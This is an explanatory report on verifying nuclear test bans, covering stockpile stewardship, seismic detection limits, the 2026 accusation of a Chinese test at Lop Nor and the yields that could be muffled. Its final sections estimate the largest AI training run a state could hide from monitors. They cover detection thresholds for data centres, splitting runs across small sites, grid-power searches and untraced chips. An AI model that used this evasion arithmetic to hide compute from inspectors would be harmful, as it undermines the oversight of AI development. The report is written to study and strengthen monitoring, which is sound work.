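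This answer depends on stockpile stewardship, the programme that Congress and President Clinton set up to maintain American warheads after testing stopped. Scientists inspect stored warheads, run experiments without nuclear explosions and use computer models to predict how the weapons would behave. Engineers replace aged parts. According to the Congressional Research Service, the programme received about $42 billion from 2001 to 2007.

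In 1999 six former secretaries of defence asked senators to imagine the United States after 30 years without a test, when nobody responsible for the weapons would have designed or tested one and the country would have gone through "an extended unlearning curve". The United States reached 30 years without a test in 2022. According to Mark Schneider, another former Pentagon official who spoke at the 2025 symposium, its weapon designers are now the least experienced since the late 1940s. Robinson said at a panel on the treaty that uncertainty about the weapons had grown without tests and would keep growing, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

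The critics also cite past problems with warheads. The United States put several new warheads into service during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Schneider quotes a 1987 Livermore report that found four designs in the 1961 stockpile had problems that only further tests could resolve. A large share of the W47 warheads on Polaris submarine missiles would have been duds. Scheber gives a more recent case in Trachtenberg: a warhead still in the stockpile failed a test before 1992, and the failure remains unexplained. Engineers changed the design, but no nuclear test has confirmed that the change worked.

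The record of stewardship is better than the former secretaries feared. In 2012 the National Research Council found that the United States was better able to maintain its weapons without testing than the earlier committee had expected. The programme had satisfactorily extended the lives of existing warheads. Miller says the laboratories have concluded in their annual reviews that testing is not needed. Richard Garwin expected confidence in the old weapons to increase as computers improved.

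But the 2012 committee's finding assumed enough money, a strong workforce and vigorous inspection of the weapons, and the committee reported problems with all three. Inspections were not producing all the data that future assessments would need, some factories were 50 years old, and a shrinking share of the weapons budget went to technical work. These findings support the critics' complaints about neglect, though better funding might solve many of the problems without a nuclear test.

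The W47 is also an imperfect comparison, because today's warheads are based on designs that the United States tested before 1992. The critics reply that years of replacing parts have made the warheads different from the versions that passed testing. Linton Brooks, who ran the government's nuclear weapons agency, acknowledged in 2005 that these small changes would increase uncertainty.

Supporters point out that the computer models match a large body of data from past tests. Critics answer that fitting a model to past tests is easier than predicting the next one. A new nuclear test would provide the most direct evidence, but even a successful one would check only one kind of warhead. The disagreement is about facts, but as long as the United States does not test, people also have to decide how much confidence they need.

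### Small gains that add up

Critics also object to judging each small test separately. The Congressional Research Service describes how a state might combine them into a programme. Its scientists would use very small tests to learn how to contain an explosion, operate their instruments and check their computer models. Muffled tests could then help them design a fission weapon. Finally, the state might set off a larger explosion anonymously on a remote ocean.

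American officials once wanted small tests. Robinson recalled in 2012 that the weapons laboratories had asked in 1995 for a limit somewhat below 1 kt, so they could check whether the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon was working. Miller proposed allowing extremely small tests, known as "whisper boosting", and says that Britain and France agreed. By his account, the laboratory directors supported the idea until Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary threatened their budgets. This is one participant's recollection, but it suggests that the directors' later support for a limit of zero is weak evidence that small tests are useless.

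Those requests do not show that every small test is valuable. The 1995 JASON study, which Schneider cites in favour of testing, found that tests of up to 500 tons would let scientists study how fusion begins in a boosted primary. Bruce Tarter, then director of Livermore, said in 1997 that 500 tons was the minimum useful yield for checking the tools that assess a weapon's performance, though tests of a few pounds could help with safety. According to the 2012 calculations, a cautious tester near modern seismic stations could hide at most about 200 tons in hard rock or 400 tons in salt. The most useful tests in this range are therefore slightly too large to hide where monitoring is good, but a state could hide them in places that only distant stations cover.

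Supporters of the treaty reply that a long series of tests gives monitors many chances to detect one. But the National Academy of Sciences admitted that less experienced countries could use hidden tests to lay useful groundwork for open testing later, if they left the treaty or it collapsed. A series of hidden tests might therefore matter little while the ban lasted but save a state time afterwards. Neither Academy committee estimated how much.

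### Confidence in the monitoring

Some critics think public studies overstate what monitors can detect. Robert Monroe, a former director of the Defense Nuclear Agency, told the Congressional Research Service that seismologists publish their advances while governments that want to cheat keep theirs secret. This warning about public sources is reasonable, but it applies less to the Academy committees, which also used classified material. The 2012 committee said it found no new technical developments that would make hidden testing easier.

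Critics have proposed ways to hide a test besides using a large cavity. Don Linger, who once directed the same agency's tests of nuclear effects, said a state could test in rock that an earlier nuclear explosion had already shattered. Broken rock absorbs more energy, so the seismic signal is weaker. American experiments with 100 tons of chemical explosive in Kazakhstan showed this effect, and Russia has similar rock at Novaya Zemlya. Linger also suggested changing the kind of radiation the device gives off, so that less of its energy shakes the ground.

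Supporters doubt that a tester could rely on either method. The amount of muffling would depend on how badly the rock had broken, which is very hard to measure. Altering the device might spoil the experiment. The National Research Council decided that only large cavities and mine blasts deserved serious discussion as ways to hide an underground test.

The critics are right that the treaty's own stations are sometimes far from test sites. The nearest one to Novaya Zemlya is 1,112 km away, compared with 249 km for the American test site in Nevada. But Norway and the United States jointly monitor Novaya Zemlya and can detect very small explosions there.

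Inspections have limits too. The Congressional Research Service cites a prediction that two telltale radioactive gases might take about 50 and 80 days to become detectable at the surface after a 1 kt explosion. The treaty allows an inspection to last up to 130 days, but the organisation's executive council could end it after 25. In 1999 Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, questioned whether a council with many members who lacked experience in nuclear matters could make such decisions well. Supporters think that even an imperfect inspection would deter cheating, because a tester could not be sure what inspectors would find.

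Schneider says in Trachtenberg that a state could hide tests of up to perhaps 10 kt by muffling them, using salt mines or testing in areas with many earthquakes. The public evidence makes this unlikely in most places. If a cavity reduced the signal from a 10 kt test by a factor of 70, the test would still look like an explosion of about 140 tons, well above the detection threshold for most of the northern continents. The Soviet test at Azgir, which was nearly as large, was muffled much less. Schneider's figure is more plausible where monitoring is poor, but even there the tester would be taking a large risk.

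### The claim that Russia is testing

In May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was probably not keeping to a zero-yield standard. The agency went further in June and said the US government had assessed that Russia had carried out tests with a nuclear yield. It gave no dates, sizes or supporting evidence.

The American government has since repeated the claim. Trachtenberg quotes an April 2025 State Department report saying that Russia has conducted supercritical tests, in which a nuclear chain reaction grows, since renewing its moratorium in 1996. In November 2025 Senator Tom Cotton said the CIA believed both Russia and China had carried out such tests. But Admiral Richard Correll had told Congress the month before that neither country had conducted a nuclear explosive test. American officials have since made a more specific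 accusation against China.

Some of this confusion may come from different definitions. Russia has historically classed experiments that release nuclear energy equal to up to 100 kg of explosive as hydronuclear, not as nuclear tests. According to Miller, the United States told the other nuclear powers during the negotiations that zero yield ruled out starting a fission reaction, and Russia and China never replied. He concludes that they did not accept the American definition. But Stephen Ledogar, who led the American negotiators, told the Senate in 1999 that Russia had categorically agreed to ban hydronuclear tests. The State Department wrote in 2007 that the nuclear powers had not agreed on criticality as the dividing line, but said in 2011 that all parties had understood the treaty to ban any nuclear yield.

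Even if the accusation is true, it does not show that the Academy studies were wrong about significance. Both committees assumed that Russia could carry out very small tests undetected. To challenge their conclusion, a critic would need to show that the tests were much larger, or that small ones had given Russia an important new weapon. Schneider relies on Foster's view that hydronuclear tests can provide high confidence in how a weapon performs at low yield. That might matter for battlefield weapons, but we can infer little from it about strategic ones.

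The accusation does make cheating look more likely. If Russia has been testing for only small gains, a senator who thought it would cheat on a ban only for a strong reason would have to reconsider. The accusation also supports the critics' complaint that the United States observes a stricter limit than its rivals. The treaty's supporters might answer that Russia has been able to do this without the treaty in force, and that bringing it into force would at least allow inspections. But inspectors would have little chance of finding evidence of a test this small.

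### How much doubt to accept

The 1999 debate also showed that people could agree on the facts and still disagree about the treaty. Warner wanted proof "beyond any reasonable doubt" before the United States accepted a permanent limit on its weapons. Under this standard, honest disagreement among experts is a reason to reject the treaty. The Academy's comparison of worlds treats doubt differently because it also counts the risks of rejecting the treaty.

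Senator Carl Levin thought the treaty's exit clause made the risk acceptable. Clinton had promised to consider withdrawing, in consultation with Congress, if officials could no longer certify an important type of warhead as safe and reliable. Levin therefore called the treaty almost "a year to year treaty". Caspar Weinberger, one of the six former defence secretaries, worried that a president would not use the clause. Their disagreement depends on how future presidents would behave, so better evidence about warheads or seismic waves would not resolve it.

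The National Academy of Sciences committee also limited its worst case to cheating it thought monitors would miss, and it assumed that American weapons would stay reliable. The critics fear that several things will go wrong all at once: Russia hides larger tests than expected, American warheads deteriorate, and no president is willing to withdraw from the treaty. The committee gave reasons to think this combination unlikely, but left it out of its comparison of worst cases.

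The 2009 commission examined these questions as part of a review of American nuclear strategy and split about evenly. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, William Perry, a former defence secretary, supported the treaty, while Schlesinger and the other opponents argued that it would not substantively benefit America's nuclear posture and would create security risks. Miller's position in 2025 also combines views from both sides. He accepts that Russia and China are testing and regrets that the United States gave up very small tests, but he would not resume American testing unless the annual stockpile review found a need for it.

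## Applying the argument to the accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear tests. He gave a date for only one, 22 June 2020. Another official later added a time, a seismic station and a magnitude. Those details are enough to estimate how large the test could have been and what China could have gained from it.

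### The accusation and the replies

According to the official text in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), DiNanno said that China had also prepared for tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons" and had used muffling to hide its activities. He did not say how large the 2020 test was. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls DiNanno's statement the first direct U.S. accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test ban. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably" carried out tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons in 2018.

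Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the details on 17 February (transcript in the Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw*, 2026). He said a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 near Lop Nor at 09:18 GMT. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, and said the signal matched neither an earthquake nor the rapid series of blasts typical of a mine. When a reporter asked whether China had carried out tests with yields of hundreds of tons or only prepared for them, Yeaw had nothing to add. He also said muffling made it impossible to tell the yield of the 2020 test.

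China denied the whole accusation, which its foreign ministry called groundless and a pretext for American testing. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the test-ban organisation in support (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, had said on 6 February that the IMS detected no event consistent with a nuclear test. But he had also said it could detect tests of about 500 tonnes or more, so his statement could not rule out a smaller one.

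On the day Yeaw spoke, Floyd said that the IMS had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that the data could not show what caused them. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation had not mentioned them earlier. Floyd's statement doesn't strictly contradict the earlier one, but anyone who read the earlier statement as clearing China was misled. China repeated its denial on 25 February and said it honours the moratorium on testing.

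### Whether there was a test

The signal was tiny, at magnitude 2.75. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) counts ten nuclear tests at Lop Nor from 1990 to 1996, with magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. Even the smallest of these produced seismic waves about 140 times larger than the signal's.

NORSAR found the same signal. According to Liang, its compression waves were strong compared with its slower sideways waves, which can indicate an explosion. But small earthquakes can look similar when only one good station has recorded them. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, said there was no strong, conclusive evidence either way (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Osugi adds that nobody has announced finding radioactive traces.

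The 12-second gap between the two events doesn't establish that they were an underground explosion and the collapse of its cavity, because earthquakes can also produce two jolts close together, as Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* points out. The coordinates that Floyd gave for the events are about 60 km apart, too far for an explosion and its cavity's collapse, but NORSAR warned that a single station cannot determine the location precisely.

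Small seismic events are also common in the region. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) looked for events in an area about 750 km across by searching three days of IMS recordings for waves resembling those of known past events. The search found 30 events, including 12 on 22 June, while the official bulletin listed only one for all three days. Their timing suggested most came from mining and other industry, though no analyst has checked them individually. A small event on that date is therefore weak evidence of a test, and the case for an explosion depends on the shape of a faint signal.

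Kitov also estimates that the official bulletin for the region is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0. By the formulas that convert magnitude to yield, this corresponds to an unmuffled explosion of 350 to 900 tons, depending on how well the rock carries seismic waves. Floyd's figure of 500 tonnes lies within that range. The 2012 National Research Council study gave a lower threshold for Asia, corresponding to 90 to 220 tons.

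Satellite images are no more conclusive. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But the site is large, and a test in a tunnel might leave nothing to see from above.

The United States may have better evidence than it has released. Yeaw said he had looked at additional data, but declined to tell Brumfiel whether there was intelligence beyond the seismic readings. Tong Zhao, a specialist on China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the claim seriously, partly because China has dug at least one new tunnel at Lop Nor and expanded its equipment areas and housing there. However, this construction could equally be for legal experiments.

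### How large it could have been

If the event was an explosion, the standard formula gives log₁₀ Y = 2.75 − 4.45 = −1.70, so the yield Y is 0.02 kt, or 20 tons. The formula for places where seismic waves travel poorly gives 50 tons. The 2012 committee applied the standard formula to large areas of China, so 20 tons is the better estimate. Osugi reports that NORSAR's range is 3 to 15 tonnes.

These figures assume no muffling. The 2012 committee's decoupling factor for hard rock was 20 to 40, but Kitov's estimate, based on chemical explosions, is only 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-shaped cavities.

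| Starting estimate | No muffling | Tunnel-shaped cavity (factor 5 to 10) | Large cavity in hard rock (20 to 40) | Large cavity in salt (70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 20 tons | 100–200 tons | 400–800 tons | 1.4 kt |
| Formula for poor transmission | 50 tons | 250–500 tons | 1–2 kt | 3.5 kt |
| NORSAR | 3–15 tons | 15–150 tons | 60–600 tons | 0.2–1 kt |

The salt column is the least likely to apply. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nor suitable for muffling because it lies in a salt lake, but a test cavity needs thick salt deep underground, and salt on the surface doesn't show that any exists there. Liang notes that China's earlier tests at the site took place in granite and other rock. A well-muffled test would therefore probably have had a yield between 400 and 800 tons. This matches the "hundreds of tons" in DiNanno's speech but doesn't confirm his claim, because the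 calculation assumes the muffling he alleged.

A test of that size would have risked detection, since by the 2012 figures a cautious tester could have hidden only 130 to 300 tons at Lop Nor. The published threshold there was magnitude 2.8, so monitors should have had nearly a 90 percent chance of detecting a magnitude 2.75 event. But a single station provided almost all the useful data, which suggests that the threshold was too optimistic.

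The case also exposes a weakness in the 2012 committee's assumption that a cheating state would want monitors to detect nothing. Monitors did detect a signal here but could not identify its source, and more than five years passed before any government publicly called it a nuclear test. A state willing to leave an ambiguous signal can test at higher yields. Under the Academy's older rule of thumb, the limit at Lop Nor triples to roughly 400 to 900 tons if the state only needs to avoid identification.

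### What China could have gained

An unmuffled test of 20 tons could have helped China check a weapon's safety or develop one with a yield well below 1 kt. According to the 2012 table, an experienced state could use a test of 400 to 800 tons to prove a compact weapon of about 1 kt, check its design codes and confirm some untested designs. Under the formula for poor transmission, the yield could have been 1 to 2 kt, but the 2002 committee thought China could not develop a new strategic warhead even with tests of that size.

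Yeaw's term "yield-producing" covers any test with a growing chain reaction, even a hydronuclear test. A station about 720 km away could hardly have detected a test that small. If China did carry out a hydronuclear test that day, the recorded magnitude is probably that of another event and so is not evidence about the test.

Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China might have been checking safety, improving a design, or learning what another country's muffled test would look like. They also suggest that a safety experiment might have gone wrong, as in Nevada in 1957, when an American device exploded with an unexpected yield of 500 tons. They cite a 2025 Pentagon report that China is probably seeking weapons below 10 kt. A hidden test of several hundred tons could help develop them. In a regional war, such a weapon might force an opponent to choose between escalating and backing down, so it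 could matter to China's neighbours without changing the balance of long-range forces.

Yeaw said he could not go into much detail about the advantages. He argued instead that states do not take such risks "without an expectation of significant gain". This is weak evidence of military significance, because a government may expect too much from a test, and what it gains may not harm its rivals much. The argument also assumes that the test took place.

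A series of tests would be more worrying than a single explosion. DiNanno spoke of "tests" in the plural, but the United States has published data for only one date. Several tests with yields of hundreds of tons could help China improve its smaller weapons and prepare for larger tests, but they would not be enough to develop a new kind of strategic weapon.

### What the two governments disagreed about

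The accusation against China raises three separate questions: whether it tested, whether a test would break its commitments, and whether a test would matter militarily. China argued only about whether it had tested. It never suggested that a small test would be legal or harmless, and its stated support for the moratorium implies that such a test would be neither.

China has signed the CTBT but not ratified it. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) notes that in 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council, including China, said that any nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's purpose. Rodgers and Bermudez object that governments have never agreed on what counts as a nuclear test. That uncertainty matters for experiments on the border between legal research and hydronuclear tests, but not for a 20-ton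 explosion.

American officials made claims about all three questions, but offered the least evidence on military significance. Yeaw quoted Paul Robinson's 1999 warning of an "intolerable disadvantage" and added that the treaty would become a "fig leaf" if states could learn a lot from tests too small to detect. The Academy studies tried to examine that condition yield by yield, but Yeaw named no yield or weapon that would let anyone check whether China had met it.

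### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025, before his officials described the Chinese test, President Trump told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In Geneva, DiNanno said the president had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests. Yeaw said the phrase did not mean a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere. He described China's preparations for tests of hundreds of tons as one possible basis for comparison, but said the president had not yet decided what to do. If JASON's 1995 finding still holds, American tests of that size would do little for the country's existing weapons.

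By October 2026 the United States had not resumed nuclear testing. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball still described a resumption as a threat and said nobody had independently confirmed the accusations against China and Russia.

On 30 September the American nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect muffled tests. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that the agency also used radiotracers, radioactive substances whose movement scientists can follow. The experiment was legal under the test ban. It may help scientists understand how tunnels muffle explosions and how gas escapes, but no chemical blast can fully show how well a cavity would hide a nuclear test.

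### How a minor test can have large effects

Russia reacted to Trump's announcement before anyone had tested. According to Osugi, Russia's defence minister proposed preparing for nuclear tests and said they could take place at Novaya Zemlya at short notice. Kimball expects that an American test would probably lead other countries to test too.

Such a chain of responses could benefit China far more than the test it is accused of hiding. If open testing became normal, China could develop new warheads using explosions of tens of kilotons, which it could not hide. Brumfiel reports the view that America's rivals would learn more from renewed testing than the United States would, as do Rodgers and Bermudez. A militarily minor test can therefore have major effects if other governments respond by testing. The size of these effects need not depend on the yield, or even on whether the test happened,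 as long as governments believe the accusation or use it to justify their own plans.

The 2012 committee doubted that the United States would need to test in response to hidden tests, but a president may decide to test anyway, to show that cheating has consequences or because restraint is hard to defend when a rival seems to have broken the rules. In his Geneva speech, DiNanno quoted the strategist Fred Iklé, who wrote in 1961 that whether a violator gains depends on what happens after the violation is detected. By that reasoning, resuming open testing would be a poor way to punish a country that has more to learn from testing than the United States does.

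Ignoring a suspected violation also has risks, since China might take silence as permission for larger tests. Yeaw said that publishing the evidence was partly meant to pressure China to stop. If the treaty were in force, the United States could ask China for an explanation or request an inspection. But an inspection could cover at most an area equal to a square about 32 km on each side, and Floyd's two locations are 60 km apart. Osugi suggests that advance notice of chemical blasts above 300 tonnes might prevent similar suspicions, but that rule would not cover an ordinary blast that produced a 20-ton signal.

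Rodgers and Bermudez recommend that governments visit one another's test sites. If the United States insists on testing, the two would prefer openly monitored tests below perhaps 500 tons to unlimited or secret ones. Allowing small tests would make them less provocative, but it would also let China do openly most of what the United States accuses it of doing in secret. Monitors would also need access to the test sites to make sure that muffled explosions stayed below the limit.

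## Working out the largest AI training run that could be hidden

Monitors have much longer to find a hidden AI training run than a hidden nuclear test. A nuclear explosion is over in a fraction of a second, and seismic stations either record it or miss it. A large training run takes weeks or months, and the data center is still there afterwards. But training produces nothing like a seismic wave that stations in other countries can record, so monitors have to look for the data center itself, its electricity supply, its chips and its staff.

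### Training runs, FLOP and H100-equivalents

An AI model is a large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To train one, a developer runs a huge quantity of examples through it and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI, puts the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5 followed by 26 zeros.

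Developers train large models in data centres, on chips built for this kind of arithmetic. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, is a common unit for comparing such chips. It can do up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their top 8-bit speeds. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

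### Buildings, cooling and electricity

The main public estimate of what monitors could find comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026). It concludes that monitors could detect most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity, as long as nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect.

How easily a site can be spotted depends mostly on its cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Very few American commercial buildings that small have a cooling tower, so a tower there would look odd in a satellite picture. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary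 air-conditioning units.

The 10 MW figure is based on a single open study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The sample apparently had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often it wrongly identified other buildings as data centres, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country.

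Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one such study can show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not that smaller sites would go undetected. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. Dan Parshall of the Canary Institute also writes in a later paper that satellites can readily detect sites above 10 MW, but he takes the figure from Koopmanschap and Barten, so his paper is not independent confirmation.

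Electricity records provide a separate check, but the amount of electricity a site uses is not enough to identify it as an AI training site. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and most data centres do no AI work. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use that much power around the clock. At 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres and far more ordinary businesses.

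The number of chips that 10 MW can support is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 1 kW for each H100-equivalent, which gives 10,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, allow about 1.2 kW, which gives about 8,300. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, allows about 1.6 kW for an H100 with its cooling, which gives about 6,200.

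Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, and Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. If that continued, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 25,000 two years later without looking any larger from above. Monitors would have to find smaller and smaller buildings to keep detecting the same amount of computing.

### From chips to FLOP

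To compare a site with a training run, one has to convert chips into FLOP. The conversion below is a simple calculation that uses published chip speeds, and none of these studies reports its results as findings:

FLOP = number of H100s × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × seconds of training

The 0.40, which Parshall also uses, allows for the time chips spend waiting for data or for each other. For 10,000 chips, the first three terms give about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the chips could complete a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, roughly a quarter of the largest known run. Because the total is proportional to the number of chips, 1,000 chips would give about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year and 16 chips about 2 × 10²³.

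These totals depend heavily on how the operator trains and for how long. The table shows how the result for 10,000 chips changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | FLOP from 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 40 percent of top speed, one year | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 20 percent of top speed | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Four and a half months | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 740 days | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit numbers | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
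| 8-bit numbers and 740 days | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 20 percent of top speed and four and a half months | 2 × 10²⁵ |

The highest result is more than 20 times the lowest. Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need only about 20,000 H100s, assuming 8-bit numbers and 740 days of training. With 16-bit numbers and one year, it would need about 80,000. Comparing estimates of hidden training therefore requires checking the number format and training time that each one assumes.

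The two periods in the table come from a formula for the longest run worth starting. If a run takes too long, a developer who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. The maximum length in years is one divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Recent growth factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 give a sum of about 2.7, so the longest worthwhile run lasts about four and a half months. Under a strict agreement, Parshall assumes yearly growth of only 6, 50 and 3 percent, which gives about two years.

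An agreement that slows progress would therefore make long, slow runs more worthwhile. The same 10,000 chips could produce more than five times as many FLOP in 740 days as in four and a half months, but monitors would also have more than five times as long to find the run.

### Dividing a run among several sites

Developers usually keep the chips for a training run close together, because the chips have to exchange results after every small batch of data. Newer methods need less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes. Google has already trained models across several data centres connected by its own fast network. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a state that uses 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each instead of one with 100,000. They think a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford to do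 this even if it made the run cost 30 percent more.

A limit on the size of each hidden nuclear test also limits what a state can learn, because ten explosions of 1 kt cannot show whether a 10 kt design works. AI training is different, because ten sites with 1,000 chips each can do almost the same training run as one site with 10,000. The largest run that an operator can hide therefore depends on how many chips it can obtain and the odds that every site stays undetected, as well as on the smallest site that monitors can detect.

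More sites mean more chances of detection, as with a long series of nuclear tests, but those chances may not be independent. If monitors found one site, they could follow its suppliers, staff and payments to the others, but a blind spot in their methods might leave every site undetected.

Dividing a run also takes extra computation, and nobody has measured how much for the largest models. In the simulations that Parshall used, splitting a run of 10²⁷ FLOP among sites of 16 chips added only about 6 percent to the computation when the chips had enough memory. But each site has to hold a complete copy of the model. When Parshall limited each site to the memory that one draft treaty would allow without registration, the run needed 27 times as many sites, or about 540,000 chips in all. A limit on memory could therefore make very small sites impractical for large models, even if monitors never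 found any of the sites.

### Searching the electricity grid

Parshall's paper, published in November 2026, estimates how hard it would be to find very small sites in the United States. The smallest it considers has 16 H100s, about the size at which the draft treaty would require registration. With its cooling, such a site uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 typical American homes. That is too much for an ordinary home to use unnoticed. A site with its own business meter would also stand out, because it would use electricity at a nearly constant rate day and night. Of 796 large buildings with measured electricity use, only six used it about as steadily.

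Utilities have found hidden electricity use on this scale before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that they used about 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The province's utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity it sent into each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the thefts by more than 80 percent. This is good evidence that grid data can reveal small sites, but theft is easier to find than other kinds of use because it leaves a gap between the electricity supplied and the electricity billed.

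Parshall counts about 235,000 American business premises where meter readings could not rule out a site of 16 chips, so inspectors would have to visit some of them. The table shows how many random visits would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years. It uses Parshall's more generous conversion from chips to FLOP.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Sites of 16 chips needed | Visits needed each year |
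|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | About 24,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | About 2,600 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | About 270 |

In the middle row, 131 of the 235,000 premises are sites, so about one visit in 1,800 would find one. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one would take about 5,300 visits over two years. Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. Under Parshall's least favourable assumptions, the three figures rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800 visits a year. The American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so most of these numbers are large but achievable.

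Far fewer visits would deter operators if they would accept at most a 10 percent risk of detection, as the 2012 National Research Council committee assumed of nuclear testers. About 95 random visits a year would create that risk for a 10²⁶ FLOP run divided among 131 sites, and about 950 would for a 10²⁵ FLOP run.

Operators might accept more than a 10 percent risk of being caught. Parshall uses a standard rule under which a rational operator breaks an agreement when the chance of being caught is below the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. Under this rule, a 10 percent limit means that the penalty is nine times the gain. If an operator thought the gain from a powerful model equaled the penalty, it would accept any risk below 50 percent.

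The estimates also assume that an inspector always recognises a site on a visit, that the electricity data are accurate and that the site takes its power from the public grid. These assumptions might hold for a government looking for illegal training by companies at home. A government worried about a rival state would need that state to share its meter data and admit inspectors. Seismic stations can record a nuclear test in another country without that country's permission, but there is no equivalent way to detect a 26-kilowatt site.

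### Counting the chips

Monitors can also start by counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures in which the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips, 15.7 million of which researchers had traced to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese customers and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

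The chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Even when the owner of chips is known, their location may not be. Epoch AI had identified the data centres holding about 15 percent of the total, although it had looked only for large ones.

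The figure of one million is a rough judgement. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had added about a million H100-equivalents to the category of other owners, as much as the estimate of everything that might be missing. Estimates for China also vary. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies had a little over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, just over 5 percent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, partly because it includes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

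Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can go missing while a government is trying to control them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and news reports account for nearly 300,000. The rest depends largely on a guess about what share of smuggling investigators have detected, which Epoch AI considers plausible at anything from 10 to 80 percent.

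The stock of chips is also growing quickly. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At that rate, a million missing H100-equivalents would become 2.6 million a year later if the unaccounted-for share stayed at about 5 percent.

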